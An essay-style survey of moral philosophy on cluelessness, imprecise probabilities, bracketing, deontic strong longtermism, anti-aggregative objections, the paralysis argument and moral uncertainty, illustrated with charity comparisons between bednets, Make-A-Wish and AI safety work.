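Someone could deny that complex cases are special. On this view, a rational person assigns a probability, however rough, to each possible effect and then maximises expected value as usual.

*Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni 2025) argues that people should sometimes decline to judge whether one outcome is more likely than another, less likely or equally likely. Suppose someone has to estimate the chance that saving a child from malaria makes the world's population larger in 500 years. Choosing 52% over 47% would be arbitrary, but it might decide where the money goes. Many philosophers therefore represent such a person's beliefs with imprecise probabilities, a set of probability functions with one for each view that the evidence allows.

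Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, give a simple example. A donor can save a child from malaria, which is worth 10, or grant a sick child's wish, which is worth 1. The future is worth −100 if the world runs out of resources and 50 if it doesn't. If the donor grants the wish, the chance of running out is 30%. If she saves the child, it is *p*, and all her evidence says is that *p* is between 30% and 80%. The expected values are:

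- Granting the wish: 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6
- Saving the child: 10 + p × (−100) + (1 − p) × 50 = 60 − 150p

Saving the child is therefore worth anything from 15 to −60, and is the better act only if *p* is below 36%. A donor who insisted on a single value of *p* would save the child if they chose 35% but grant the wish if they chose the midpoint, 55%. The direct benefits, 10 against 1, hardly affect the answer.

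### Does cluelessness undermine altruists' priorities?

*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) applies this reasoning to two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children, which cost about $7,500 each on average. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bednets and, by GiveWell's 2018 estimate, saves a young child's life for about $4,500. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their resources, will choose the bednets because saving a life is better than granting a wish.

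Mogensen replies that this is true only if all else is equal, and it almost certainly isn't. If the future holds 10^14 lives, changing the risk of extinction by 1 in 10^14 matters as much as one life. Saving a child could easily raise or lower the risk by more than that, through its effects on population, economic growth or the pace of invention. Mogensen thinks the evidence is so poor that a rational person's set of probabilities will include some on which Make-A-Wish does more expected good.

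He combines this with a decision rule called maximality, which permits any act unless some alternative has a higher expected value on *every* probability function in the set. Under this rule, someone who cares only about the impartial good may give to either charity. He expects the same result for GiveWell's other top charities, and he doubts that work on existential risk would be obligatory, because there is so little evidence that it succeeds.

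Maximality has problems too. Suppose someone has no precise view about whether it will rain next Tuesday. One bet pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, but maximality can permit turning down each in turn. A stricter rule ranks acts by their lowest expected value. In the example with the two children, this favours granting the wish, since 6 is better than −60. But Mogensen thinks rationality can't require such extreme pessimism.

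Another rule permits an act only if it is the best option on at least one admissible probability function. With just two charities, it gives the same answer as maximality. With more, Make-A-Wish might never be the best option. If bednets do harm because the world is overpopulated, paying for family planning should do more good than granting wishes, and if they do harm in some other way, there may be a charity that deals with that too. Mogensen isn't sure that suitable alternatives exist.

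Mogensen's argument also seems to justify far too much. If nobody can tell whether saving children from malaria is good for the far future, nobody can tell whether giving them malaria is bad for it. An impartial consequentialist who followed maximality would then be permitted to fund a charity that destroyed bednets. This is a strong reason to think the argument has gone wrong somewhere, but it doesn't show where. Mogensen is inclined to believe that effective altruists' usual priorities are correct, but he doesn't know of a decision theory that supports them without understating how uncertain people are.

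The weakest step is probably the claim that the range of probabilities is so wide. Mogensen says he can't prove that it must be and appeals to intuition. Greaves adds that evidence conflicts in similar ways when people choose a career, decide whether to have children or vote on taxes. Most people use their judgment in these cases and don't feel paralysed. They may be too relaxed, but it would be odd to demand much more certainty from someone choosing a charity than from a government deciding whether to go to war.

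### What if nobody has thought of the main effects?

Imprecise probabilities still require a list of possible outcomes, and the list may leave out the most important ones. A monk in the year 1200 who wanted to protect humanity's long-term survival might worry about plague, famine and divine punishment, but he would have no concept of a nuclear weapon, an engineered virus or an artificial mind. If he endowed a school, he might slightly hasten the growth of science, which would one day produce both vaccines and hydrogen bombs. He could set aside some probability for "something I haven't thought of", but he couldn't tell whether it counted for or against the school.

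People today may be in much the same position. *Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred 2026), a call for essays on cluelessness, sets out DiGiovanni's version of this argument. He claims that an impartial altruist can prefer one act to another only if they think it has a higher expected value, in a broad sense. He also claims that people needn't always force themselves to make a best guess, and that their understanding of the consequences is too coarse to compare acts, whether they use formal models or informal arguments. If these claims are right, altruists have no impartial reason to prefer any act to any other.

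The obvious reply is to treat unknown effects as zero on average, like those of helping the old woman. DiGiovanni answers that this symmetry between good and bad effects is fragile, because learning of one new effect would change people's beliefs about the rest. This doesn't seem decisive, since someone about to look at a tossed coin knows she will soon be certain how it landed, but 50% is still the right probability until she looks. A better objection is that the unknown effects of people's plans are not random. The monk's school systematically promotes knowledge, and nobody in 1200 could say whether more knowledge would be good for the year 2000, which isn't obvious even now.

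No one has decisively answered DiGiovanni's argument. A competition that offered a prize of up to $50,000 for a decisive critique or an original solution drew 76 essays, but the judges, who included DiGiovanni and Mogensen, didn't award that prize.

Friederich finds it hard to name anything a medieval peasant could have changed to improve life for people thousands of years later. The present may be different if the risk of extinction is much higher than before, or if people will soon build AI that locks in civilisation's values. In either case, people alive now can at least name some of the dangers and the institutions that control them.

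### Is existential risk easier to judge than aid?

Greaves sees cluelessness as a reason to work on the far future directly. According to Friederich, her 2021 paper with MacAskill treats complex cluelessness as a possible problem for longtermism, but in a 2020 lecture she suggested that people troubled by the side effects of aid should choose projects for their long-run effects from the start. Her examples were reducing the risks of extinction and of permanent dystopia. If far-future effects largely determine which act is best, it makes sense to aim for good ones rather than hope that bednets happen to have them.

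Trying to prevent extinction may require less long-range forecasting than it appears to, because extinction is permanent. To judge whether a project does good, one mainly has to know whether it makes a catastrophe less likely over the next few decades and whether humanity's survival is good on the whole. What happens in later millennia affects how much good the project does, but one doesn't have to predict it in any detail.

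That is fortunate, because there is very little evidence that people can make such predictions. Mogensen notes that the idea of deliberately improving civilisation's long-run future arguably took hold only in the 1790s, with Enlightenment thinkers such as Condorcet and Godwin, so nobody has seen how even a 300-year plan turns out. He adds that intuitive guesses about which projects will work have done badly where people can check them. The population fears that Paul Ehrlich and others raised in the 1960s and 1970s had largely not come true 50 years later. A few famous failures don't show how accurate long-range forecasts are in general, but nobody has a centuries-long record of successes to set against them.

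Even over a few decades, work on existential risk can backfire. Friederich gives several examples:

- Research on reflecting sunlight away from Earth might reduce warming, but it might also make governments less willing to cut emissions.
- Cutting nuclear arsenals might make a first strike more tempting, because the other side could retaliate less.
- Making pathogens more dangerous in order to study them might help prevent pandemics, but it might also cause an outbreak or help someone build a weapon.
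- Safety-minded developers who try to stay ahead in AI might cause others to build it sooner, before anyone knows how to control it.

These effects are of the insensitive kind, so people can't dismiss them as random noise. They are also hard to test. GiveWell can examine what happened in villages that received bednets, but nobody can compare a hundred worlds that funded AI safety with a hundred that didn't. Greaves and MacAskill's fallback is to fund research until a good project turns up. That is also hard to test, because two of the four examples are themselves research.

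The case for AI safety work depends heavily on the chance that it backfires, as a rough calculation shows. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion of AI safety work cuts existential risk by 1 in 100,000. Suppose instead that the work has a probability *q* of raising the risk by that amount, and otherwise cuts it by the same amount. The expected cut is then (1 − 2q) × 10^-5. With 10^14 future lives, if the evidence limits *q* to between 10% and 40%, the work saves between 200 million and 800 million lives in expectation, far more than the 250,000 that bednets would save directly. If *q* could be anywhere from 10% to 60%, the expected result ranges from 800 million lives saved to 200 million lost, and maximality no longer requires the work.

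If there are 10^24 future lives, both ends of the range are 10 billion times as large, but nobody is any closer to knowing whether the work does good or harm. This seriously limits the argument from astronomical numbers, because a vast future can make up for a tiny probability of success but not for ignorance about whether an act helps or hurts.

The target does matter, though. Suppose that *q* is between 10% and 40%, so that AI safety work cuts the risk by at least 2 in a million, and that the side effects of $1 billion of bednets change the risk by at most 1 in a million in either direction. AI safety is then the better choice on every admissible probability, even though nobody can say whether bednets are better than Make-A-Wish. Asteroid detection is about as unlikely to backfire as any project could be, but on Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $1 billion on it cuts the risk by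 only about 3 in a trillion, and the side effects of hiring a few thousand engineers could be larger than that.

Ordinary aid is therefore much easier to judge by its effects over the next few decades, while work on existential risk is probably somewhat easier to judge by its effects on the far future. This second advantage varies by project. It is strong for work with a large intended effect and no obvious way to backfire, such as better protective equipment for pandemics, and much weaker for anything that might speed up an arms race.

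### Could people set aside what they can't judge?

Most people would respond to the two-charity case by ignoring the effects they can't assess and saving the child. Kollin and colleagues try to turn this instinct, which they call bracketing, into a precise theory. Pure time preference wouldn't capture the instinct, because people can be more clueless about some near effects than about some distant ones.

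In their "bottom-up" version, one considers each person affected and leaves out anyone for whom it is unclear which act is better. In the example, saving the first child is better for that child by 10, granting the second child's wish is better for the second child by 1, and the effect on future people is unclear. With future people left out, the donor compares 10 with 1 and so should save the first child.

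This version can recommend an act that is certain to turn out worse. In the next table, nobody has any idea how likely rain is, and the numbers show how well off each person ends up.

| Act | Ann, Ben and Cal if it rains | Ann, Ben and Cal if it's dry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 |
| B | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 |

B produces a total of 20 in either case, and A produces only 11. But it is unclear which act is better for Ben and which is better for Cal, so the bottom-up version leaves both of them out and recommends A because it is better for Ann. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a "top-down" version, which looks for the largest groups for which the comparison is clear. The comparison is clear for all three people together, so this version recommends B. In the charity case, the largest such group is the two children, so it still recommends saving the child.

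Both versions can rank acts in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. Kollin and colleagues reply that people can avoid losing value to such circles by choosing in a suitable way over time. Both versions are also hard to apply to people whose existence depends on the choice, since it may make no sense to ask which act is better for them. One fix is to count regions of space and time instead of individuals. The simpler version still attracts interest, and *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) presents it as a "person-centered" response to cluelessness.

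A consequentialist may be uncomfortable choosing as if future people didn't exist. They matter as much as present people, and not knowing how an act affects them seems a poor reason to ignore them. But taking these unknown effects into account may leave us with no reason to save a child from malaria, which would be worse.

Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favours helping people in the near term over work on the far future, but this depends on how likely a catastrophe is. If only people alive now count, AI safety work does about a third as much good as bednets when the risk of catastrophe this century is 0.1%. If the risk is 5%, the median estimate among AI researchers in the 2018 survey, and the work removes the same share of the risk, it does 16 times as much good as bednets. If nobody can tell whether the work raises or lowers the risk, bracketing leaves out its effect on present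 people too, and so favours bednets.

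## Does the priority bind people who reject consequentialism?

Suppose that spending on existential risk has more expected value than anything else. A consequentialist can conclude from this alone that people ought to spend their money that way, but a deontologist can't, since a side-constraint may forbid the best option or a prerogative may permit a lesser one. A mother who wants to spend $10,000 on her daughter's education can agree that reducing the risk of extinction would be a better use of the money and still deny that she has a duty to give it away.

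Greaves and MacAskill think most deontologists should accept such duties anyway. Their conclusion, which they call deontic strong longtermism, is that in the most important decisions people face today, one subjectively ought to choose an option that is close to the best for the far future and that does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

### The stakes-sensitivity argument

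Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. When a great deal of value is at stake, no serious side-constraints apply and the personal prerogatives are comparatively minor, one ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
2. In the most important decisions people face today, a great deal of value is at stake, no serious side-constraints apply and the personal prerogatives are comparatively minor.
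3. Therefore, in those decisions, one ought to choose an option that is close to the best.

If axiological strong longtermism is true, any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future and does most of its good there. The claim about duty then follows.

The first premise says only that minor considerations give way when enough is at stake. It allows that some acts, such as torture, are wrong whatever the stakes, and that others, such as saving one's own child, are always permissible. Kant held that one must not lie even to save a friend's life, and most people think he was wrong because the friend's life matters so much more than the lie. Prerogatives seem to give way too. In wartime, people may have to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and accept serious risks to their own lives. The philosopher Thomas Nagel observed that public morality tends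 to be more consequentialist than private morality, and Greaves and MacAskill suggest that this is partly because governments usually make decisions with more at stake.

The second premise is most plausible for someone who has already decided to give $10,000 away. On the estimates for a future of 10^14 lives, she would save two or three people by spending the money on bednets, and the equivalent of 10,000 by spending it on AI safety. Choosing AI safety costs her no more than choosing bednets, and she doesn't have to kill, deceive or rob anyone to do it.

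The wartime example does show that duties depend on the stakes. But a soldier defends people who already exist, many of whom face death or oppression if he stays at home. A deontologist can agree that he has to fight and still doubt that the same is true when the stakes consist of tiny chances for people who may never exist. (A few philosophers, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson, reject the idea of a good outcome altogether. Greaves and MacAskill reply that even they have to explain why small constraints give way in emergencies, and that the explanation will probably support a similar argument.)

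### Do people have duties to those whose existence depends on the choice?

Parfit's non-identity problem arises because large policies affect who is born. They change where people work and whom they marry, and even a small delay can change which child is conceived, so after a few centuries nearly everyone alive is probably someone who would not have existed under a different policy. Suppose a government chooses a policy that leaves people in the year 2500 poor but with lives worth living, and that other, happier people would have lived instead under a better policy. It is hard to say whom the government wronged, because the poor people would not have existed under the better policy and so are no worse off.

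Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, uses the problem to argue that a future can be astronomically better without anyone having a duty to bring it about. In his main example, Hiroko has an infection that will clear up within a year. If she conceives now, her child will be blind. If she waits, she will have a different child, who can see. Mogensen assumes that blindness makes a life go less well, and he accepts that it would be better if Hiroko waited. But he doubts that she has to, and compares her choice with two others:

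- If she could have only a blind child or no child, she may have the blind child.
- If she could have only a sighted child or no child, she may have no child.

If Hiroko may choose a blind child over no child, and no child over a sighted one, it would be surprising if it were wrong for her to choose a blind child over a sighted one. Mogensen thinks that anyone who accepts all three claims needs to explain how they fit together, and he finds the obvious explanations inadequate. One is that remaining childless might be a great sacrifice, so she may have a blind child when that is her only chance to have a child. But this seems permissible even if she would be equally happy without children. Another is that having a sighted child would make the outcome better. But having a happy child instead of none may also make the outcome better, and few people think that couples have a duty to do that.

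Hiroko's choice involves one child, while the far future may involve 10^14 people. Mogensen replies by imagining that Hiroko faces the same choice 10^14 times. If the sighted child would be better off by 5 units each time, always refusing to wait would mean a total loss of 5 × 10^14 units. But he thinks that if she does nothing wrong the first time, she does nothing wrong by repeating the choice.

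This step is open to question. Someone who walks past one charity collector does nothing wrong, but someone who resolves never to help anybody plausibly does. So choices that are each permissible might together form an impermissible plan.

Mogensen explains how so much value could fail to create a duty by distinguishing two things a reason can do. It can justify an act that would otherwise be wrong, or require an act that would otherwise be optional, and it may be much stronger in one role than in the other. For example, you may break a lunch appointment to save a stranger at great risk to your own life. You may also play video games instead of taking that risk. But you may not break the appointment just to play video games. The chance to save the stranger is therefore a strong justification, even though it has little power to require.

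On the view Mogensen explores, a possible person's happiness works in the same way. It can justify having a child despite the burdens on others, but it never requires anyone to have one. A possible person's misery does require people not to create them. This fits what most people believe about having children. It also permits humanity to continue even though some future lives will be terrible, because the good lives justify the risk of the bad ones. On this view, working for a better future would be admirable but not obligatory.

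Greaves and MacAskill reply that this would excuse governments from acting on climate change. Most of the expected damage will fall on people not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change who those people are. If nobody can have a duty to make the future better by changing who lives in it, concern for people's welfare gives governments hardly any duty to cut emissions for the sake of people in the 22nd century. They think this conclusion is clearly wrong.

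Mogensen's view does leave some reasons for climate policy, since some of the harm will fall on people alive now, and some may be severe enough to make future lives not worth living. But these reasons seem incomplete, because a government that ruined the climate after everyone now alive had died would still appear to do something wrong, even if the survivors' lives were barely tolerable. One could explain this by giving future people rights that don't depend on whether they would otherwise have existed. *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future* (Floris 2026) defends a view of this general kind, on which distant future people already have a moral status as "expected persons", and so have at least some rights now.

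The climate reply supports a duty to improve future lives more strongly than a duty to ensure that there are any. A permanent dictatorship would have victims, whoever they turned out to be, and their rights could explain why people must prevent it. If an asteroid killed everyone, there would be no later people whose rights had been violated.

Mogensen's objection depends on a form of deontology on which duties to help are owed to particular people, or on which we never have a duty to act for the sake of possible people's happiness. It doesn't require any constraint on doing harm. A deontologist who recognises a general duty to promote the good, limited only by constraints and prerogatives, has no reason to accept the objection.

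### Can tiny chances for many outweigh one person's life?

T. M. Scanlon imagined a man called Jones trapped under equipment at a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. To free him, someone would have to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match that has another hour to run. Many people think we should free Jones however many viewers are watching.

If the viewers' enjoyment adds up, it would be better to leave Jones there when enough people are watching. No side-constraint or prerogative is relevant, so Greaves and MacAskill's first premise implies that we ought to let the match continue. Mogensen takes this case as a counterexample to the principle behind their argument.

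If "better than" is transitive, sparing enough people an interruption to a football match is a better outcome than freeing Jones, contrary to the possible reply that no amount of enjoyment adds up to his pain. It would be better to relieve a thousand people whose pain was only slightly less intense than his, and better still to relieve a million whose pain was slightly less intense than theirs. After enough such steps, we get to a huge number of people who merely miss part of the match.

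Duties needn't be transitive in the same way. Mogensen repeats a case in which one ought to divert a train so that it kills one person rather than let it kill five. One also ought to let the five die rather than push her in front of the train, which would stop it and leave her alive, but with a life barely worth living. But it isn't true that one ought to divert the train rather than push her, since pushing is better for her and worse for nobody.

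*Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views* (Heikkinen 2022) applies this kind of view to longtermist projects. In one example, Lisa has $1 million for medical treatment and can either save one person's life or set up a foundation that will treat at least a million minor ailments over several hundred years. In another, Sarah has $1 million and can either give it to about a thousand very poor households or fund AI research that has a tiny chance of greatly benefiting a vast number of future people. If one adds up all the benefits, Lisa should set up the foundation and Sarah should fund the research. Heikkinen considers two kinds of theory that reject this method. Non-aggregative theories require us always to satisfy the strongest individual claim. Partially aggregative theories let us add up weaker claims only if they are close enough in strength to the strongest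 one.

Suppose $10,000 would pay for a treatment that saves one person from certain death, and the same money spent on AI safety would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10^-10. Suppose also, generously to the longtermist, that each of the 10^14 future people will exist anyway and stands to lose 50 years of life. The AI safety spending would then give each of them 10^-10 × 50 years of expected life, or about a sixth of a second.

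| View | What it compares | What it recommends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full aggregation | 10^14 × 10^-10 = 10,000 expected lives, against one life | AI safety |
| No aggregation | A sixth of a second for one person, against 50 years for another | The treatment |
| Partial aggregation | The same two claims, with the smaller one too weak to count | The treatment |

With 10^24 future people instead of 10^14, the expected number of lives saved rises to 10^14, which makes the outcome better. The other two views still recommend the treatment, because each person's claim is still worth a sixth of a second, however many others have the same claim.

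The table shows each person's claim as it stands before anyone knows what will happen, which philosophers call the ex ante perspective. Heikkinen defends this perspective with an example from Johann Frick. One vaccine would leave each of a million children with a 1% risk of death, while another would save most of them but certainly kill 10,000 whose names doctors already know. The expected number of deaths is the same, yet the first vaccine seems clearly better.

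The alternative is the ex post perspective, which considers the complaints of whoever would actually die. Curran (2025) argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that this perspective doesn't help the longtermist with catastrophes, although it looks more promising. If each of the 10^14 people faced a separate risk, the $10,000 would almost certainly save about 10,000 of them, and the donor could cite those lives to justify letting the patient die. But a catastrophe kills everyone or no one, so the donor can be almost certain that her money won't affect whether anyone dies. Each of the 10^14 complaints therefore shrinks to 10^-10 of its full strength.

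Curran decides whether such weak claims should count at all by asking what people may refuse to do for each other. If a child is choking across a road and Harry can help only by accepting a very small risk that a car will hit him, it would be wrong for him to refuse. Curran argues that if Harry may not put his tiny risk ahead of the child's life, 10^14 people may not combine their tiny risks to outweigh the dying patient's claim. She concludes that choosing the research could be impermissible, not merely optional.

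Greaves and MacAskill answer that this kind of reasoning would rule out too many duties. A Briton who fought in the Second World War, or a citizen who votes, would give any other individual only a tiny expected benefit, but in at least some such cases the person clearly has a duty to act. Heikkinen replies that small benefits can matter a lot when no larger claim competes with them. People may have a duty to vote, but not if voting means leaving someone to die on the way to the polling station. Greaves and MacAskill concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up the chance to save many identified people.

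Mogensen replies more convincingly that if one certain death always outweighed any number of small risks, a doctor would have to save one dying patient instead of vaccinating a whole country, even if vaccination would save billions of people. Heikkinen accepts that this can't be right. Following Frick, he suggests that the strongest individual claim is only one of the things that matter, and he stipulates that Sarah's research has higher expected value than the gift to poor households, but not overwhelmingly higher. This saves the theory but gives up most of the objection, since longtermists think the difference is overwhelming.

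In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran considers a similar problem for contractualism, the theory that an act is right if it accords with principles nobody could reasonably reject. A volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing all 10 million people in a city. An engineering project would remove the danger, but the same money could save one patient, Donald, from certain death. The project saves 5,000 lives in expectation, yet her argument seems to favour Donald. She replies that a government can justify a large programme of disaster protection, because some disasters are bound to happen and the programme will almost certainly save lives eventually. She doubts that anyone could assemble enough projects against existential catastrophe to make saving lives almost certain, because each project reduces the probability of catastrophe so little.

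This depends on how large the risk is and how much of it a society could remove. Greaves and MacAskill estimate the AI risk at 0.1%, so eliminating it would improve each person's chance of survival by only 1 in 1,000. If the risk is 5%, eliminating it would improve that chance by 1 in 20. Harry surely wouldn't have to accept a 1 in 20 chance of being killed to save the child. So by Curran's test, claims of that size may count and add up, and a partially aggregative theory could require a society to act even though it lets a single donor choose the patient.

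The objection also counts against ordinary charity. Suppose a $5 bednet protects two people, and it takes $4,000 worth of bednets to save one life. That $4,000 protects 1,600 people, each of whom had only a small chance of being the one who died. Under a theory that ignored such chances, it would be better to spend $1 million on an operation for one dying patient than on bednets that would save 250 people. Curran acknowledges that much public health work has this structure, and she wonders whether any theory can adequately handle both Jones-like cases and large shared risks.

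So this objection depends on a theory that limits aggregation and also treats a small chance of death as a small claim. Many deontologists accept neither idea. They think the number of people matters in the ordinary way, and object only to certain means of helping them.

### How much may morality ask?

According to the second premise, prerogatives are comparatively minor. This is easiest to believe when a donor is choosing between charities or a graduate is choosing between careers that do good, and harder to believe when a donor is deciding how much to give or a society is deciding how much of its income to spend on the far future. If $100 does as much good as saving 100 lives, almost anything people buy for themselves looks minor by comparison.

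Greaves and MacAskill say they have nothing to add to the debate about how demanding morality is, except that even if there is an absolute limit on the sacrifice morality can require, rich societies and the vast majority of people in them are nowhere near it. This is probably true, but it supports only a duty to do a good deal more than people do now. On some of the assumptions Greaves and Tarsney consider, about 71% of world income should go to reducing existential risk, and a society could reach a reasonable limit long before spending that much.

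The protection a prerogative gives depends on its form. Samuel Scheffler's version lets people give their own interests more weight than they have impartially, say 1,000 times as much. Someone could then refuse to give $4,000 to save one life with bednets if losing the money would be as bad for her as losing a thousandth of a 50-year life, or about 18 days. The same $4,000 spent on AI safety does as much good as saving 4,000 lives, so she could refuse to give it only if the loss were as bad for her as dying four times over. In principle, she would even have to give up her own life for that benefit. If 10^24 future lives are at stake, no plausible multiplier would protect her.

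If morality sets a fixed limit on what it can demand, say a tenth of someone's income, that limit is the same whether the future holds 10^14 people or 10^24. A deontologist who wants to resist the argument as too demanding therefore needs a limit that doesn't rise with the stakes. Such a limit is awkward in emergencies, since a war may require people to risk everything, but it may still be reasonable for a constant, lifelong demand.

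The philosopher Charlotte Franziska Unruh, who argues against a moral duty to make the future go best, points out that causing harm seems worse than failing to produce a benefit. If so, failing to bring about a good future is less serious than ruining one, and a person who lives an ordinary decent life may have done nothing wrong. This is a plausible limit on how much people have to sacrifice. But it does little to settle which charity a donor should choose, because funding bednets and funding AI safety are both ways of helping.

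The same asymmetry makes some duties stronger. A laboratory that carelessly makes a dangerous virus, or a company that builds an AI it can't control, imposes a risk on other people. Neither can defend itself by saying that nobody has to make the future as good as possible. Deontologists can therefore hold people who create existential risks to a much stricter standard than bystanders who could help reduce them.

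### Does a ban on causing harm forbid nearly everything?

The second premise also assumes that no serious side-constraints apply to giving money or choosing a career. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) give a reason to doubt this in *The paralysis argument*. Driving to the supermarket for milk slightly delays other drivers, and so may change which children they conceive. Those children and their descendants will have road accidents that would not otherwise have happened, and other accidents will not happen. Over the centuries, one trip may cause and prevent thousands or even millions of deaths.

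Consequentialists can hope that these effects balance in expectation, as the previous section explained. Deontologists face a harder problem, because most of them don't think that preventing one death makes up for causing another. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a box containing enchanted dice. If you shake the box, you gain $1, and depending on the roll you either save a life or kill someone. Most deontologists would say that you must not shake it, even if the two results are equally likely. Yet driving to the supermarket for milk seems to be the same sort of gamble, since you gain something small and may cause or prevent deaths.

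The argument relies on two asymmetries. The first, which Unruh discusses in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), is that people have a stronger reason not to cause harm than not to let it happen, other things being equal. The second, which MacAskill and Mogensen add, is that the reason against harming someone is stronger than the reason to give someone else an equal benefit. This explains why a driver hurrying to save five people from the tide may not run over one person on the path.

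They deny that there is a matching bonus for doing good oneself. If you have one dose of a drug and can either use it to save one person or let someone else use it to save five, you should let them use it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that doing harm counts ten times as much as allowing it, while benefits count the same whether one does them or allows them. A trip that unpredictably causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000 others scores

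−10 × 1,000 + 1,000 = −9,000

If you stay at home, you merely allow whatever deaths and rescues occur, so the score is −1,000 + 1,000 = 0. Nothing you could buy at the supermarket would make up the difference. The same reasoning applies to almost any other act, so you should apparently do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen think this conclusion is absurd, and they offer the argument as a problem for standard deontology.

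One response, suggested by Lenman, is to ignore effects that nobody could foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that there is no good cutoff for which effects to ignore. Suppose a button has a chance of killing one person that is just small enough to ignore. If you then learn that it has the same chance of killing a million people, you should certainly reconsider.

Another response is that the driver isn't responsible for harm that comes about through other people's choices. But someone who sells weapons to a murderous dictator seems responsible for the resulting deaths, even though the dictator's soldiers fire the guns.

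It might also help that driving to the supermarket is no worse for anyone in expectation. Each person is as likely to gain from the unforeseen effects as to lose, so the driver could justify the trip to everyone in advance. MacAskill and Mogensen object with a case from Frances Kamm, in which a town considers buying an automated ambulance that will run over a pedestrian whenever necessary to save more patients on board. MacAskill and Mogensen think buying it would be wrong, even though everyone in the town might be safer with it.

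The comparison is less convincing than it looks. The town knows exactly how its ambulance will kill people, and killing pedestrians to save passengers is part of how it works, whereas the driver going for milk has no idea how anyone will die and no reason to think that staying at home would be safer for anybody. So a deontologist can reasonably forbid machines that run people over to save others without forbidding ordinary traffic.

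MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different way to avoid paralysis. The argument for paralysis assumes that the foreseeable good an act does is small compared with its unforeseeable effects, which may be false of acts that aim to improve the whole future. On the AI estimate for 10^14 lives, $9,000 of AI safety work does as much good as saving 9,000 people, just enough to offset the score of −9,000. A trip that enabled more than $9,000 of this work would therefore be permissible. If the trip caused and prevented a million deaths instead, it would have to enable over $9 million of it. This approach means devoting nearly one's whole life to the far future, which MacAskill and Mogensen accept. Deontologists who adopted it could no longer object that consequentialism is too demanding.

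The escape is available only to deontologists who think large enough benefits can outweigh harm. The online essay *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* describes a moderate view on which killing one person to save three is wrong, but killing one to save billions is permissible. Someone who thinks no benefit could justify causing an innocent death can't use this escape. Someone who doubts that anyone knows which acts improve the far future can't use it either, because they have no expected benefit to weigh against the harm.

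Few deontologists are likely to need this way out, however, because the argument applies only to theories that forbid causing harm, including harm that nobody intends or could trace. Catholic moral theology, for example, traditionally forbids intentionally killing the innocent, which someone driving to buy milk does not do. Deontologists who limit their constraints to intended harm, or to risks that make identifiable people worse off in expectation, can permit such everyday trips without requiring people to dedicate their lives to the far future.

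## What should someone do who is unsure which moral theory is right?

A donor who has followed the disputes over future people and side-constraints may well still be unsure who is right. She might have some credence in the total view, more in a person-affecting view and a little in a theory on which killing is always wrong. Learning more about asteroids or AI won't remove this moral uncertainty, and she still has to decide where to donate.

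MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that she should treat it much as people treat uncertainty about facts. Each theory gives every option some degree of choiceworthiness, meaning the strength of the reasons for choosing it. She multiplies each theory's verdict by her credence in that theory, adds up the results and chooses the option with the highest total:

EC(a) = Σ C(T) · CW_T(a)

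Here C(T) is her credence in theory *T*, and CW_T(a) is how choiceworthy act *a* is according to *T*.

Their main argument is that it would be odd to treat moral and factual uncertainty differently. Sophie is certain that she shouldn't eat an animal that is a person, but she doesn't know whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether she knows too little about chickens' minds or is unsure what makes something a person. If only factual doubts mattered, she might have to work out which kind of doubt she had before deciding whether to eat chicken. Uncertainty about moral truths can matter even if those truths are necessary and so have no real chances attached. The thousandth digit of π is also necessary, but someone who hasn't worked it out should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is a 7.

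### How can one compare value across theories?

Suppose the donor has 10% credence in the total view and 90% in a person-affecting view, and her options score as follows under each theory.

| Option | Total view | Person-affecting view | Expected choiceworthiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk reduction | 1,000,000 | 10 | 100,009 |
| Bednets | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Risk reduction, rescaled | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
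| Bednets, rescaled | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

In the first two rows, risk reduction wins by about a hundred to one, although she is 90% sure that bednets are the better choice. But the numbers may only compare options within each theory, so that their scale is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. If so, she can rescale each theory to run from 0 to 1 without changing its ranking of the options or her credence in it, and bednets then win by nine to one.

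To work out an option's expected choiceworthiness, someone unsure between two moral theories needs to know how a unit of value on one compares with a unit on the other. Some philosophers think there is no answer, in which case expected choiceworthiness has no meaning when the theories conflict. *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) describes several more hopeful approaches.

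One approach is to look for something the theories agree about. The total view and a person-affecting view can agree on how good it is to save someone who already exists, and disagree only about whether extra people count. This supports scoring bednets at 1,000 under both theories, as the first two rows do. Common ground is much harder to find between, say, utilitarianism and Kant's ethics. If a utilitarian thinks you must push one person in front of a train to save five, and a Kantian thinks you must not, nothing in either theory settles which mistake would be worse.

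A second approach gives theories equal influence by equalising the spread of their scores. The 0-to-1 scale does this, but it can make the ranking of two options depend on a third. Suppose the donor hears of another charity that scores 1,000,000 on both theories. She should support it. But on the person-affecting view's new scale, bednets drop from 1 to about 0.001, so risk reduction now beats bednets by 0.1 to 0.0009. It is strange that adding a third charity should reverse the order of the other two. She could avoid this by fixing the scale over all possible options, but it is hard to say what those are. When theories have nothing in common, MacAskill and his co-authors equalise the variance of the scores instead of their range. With only two options, this also favours bednets.

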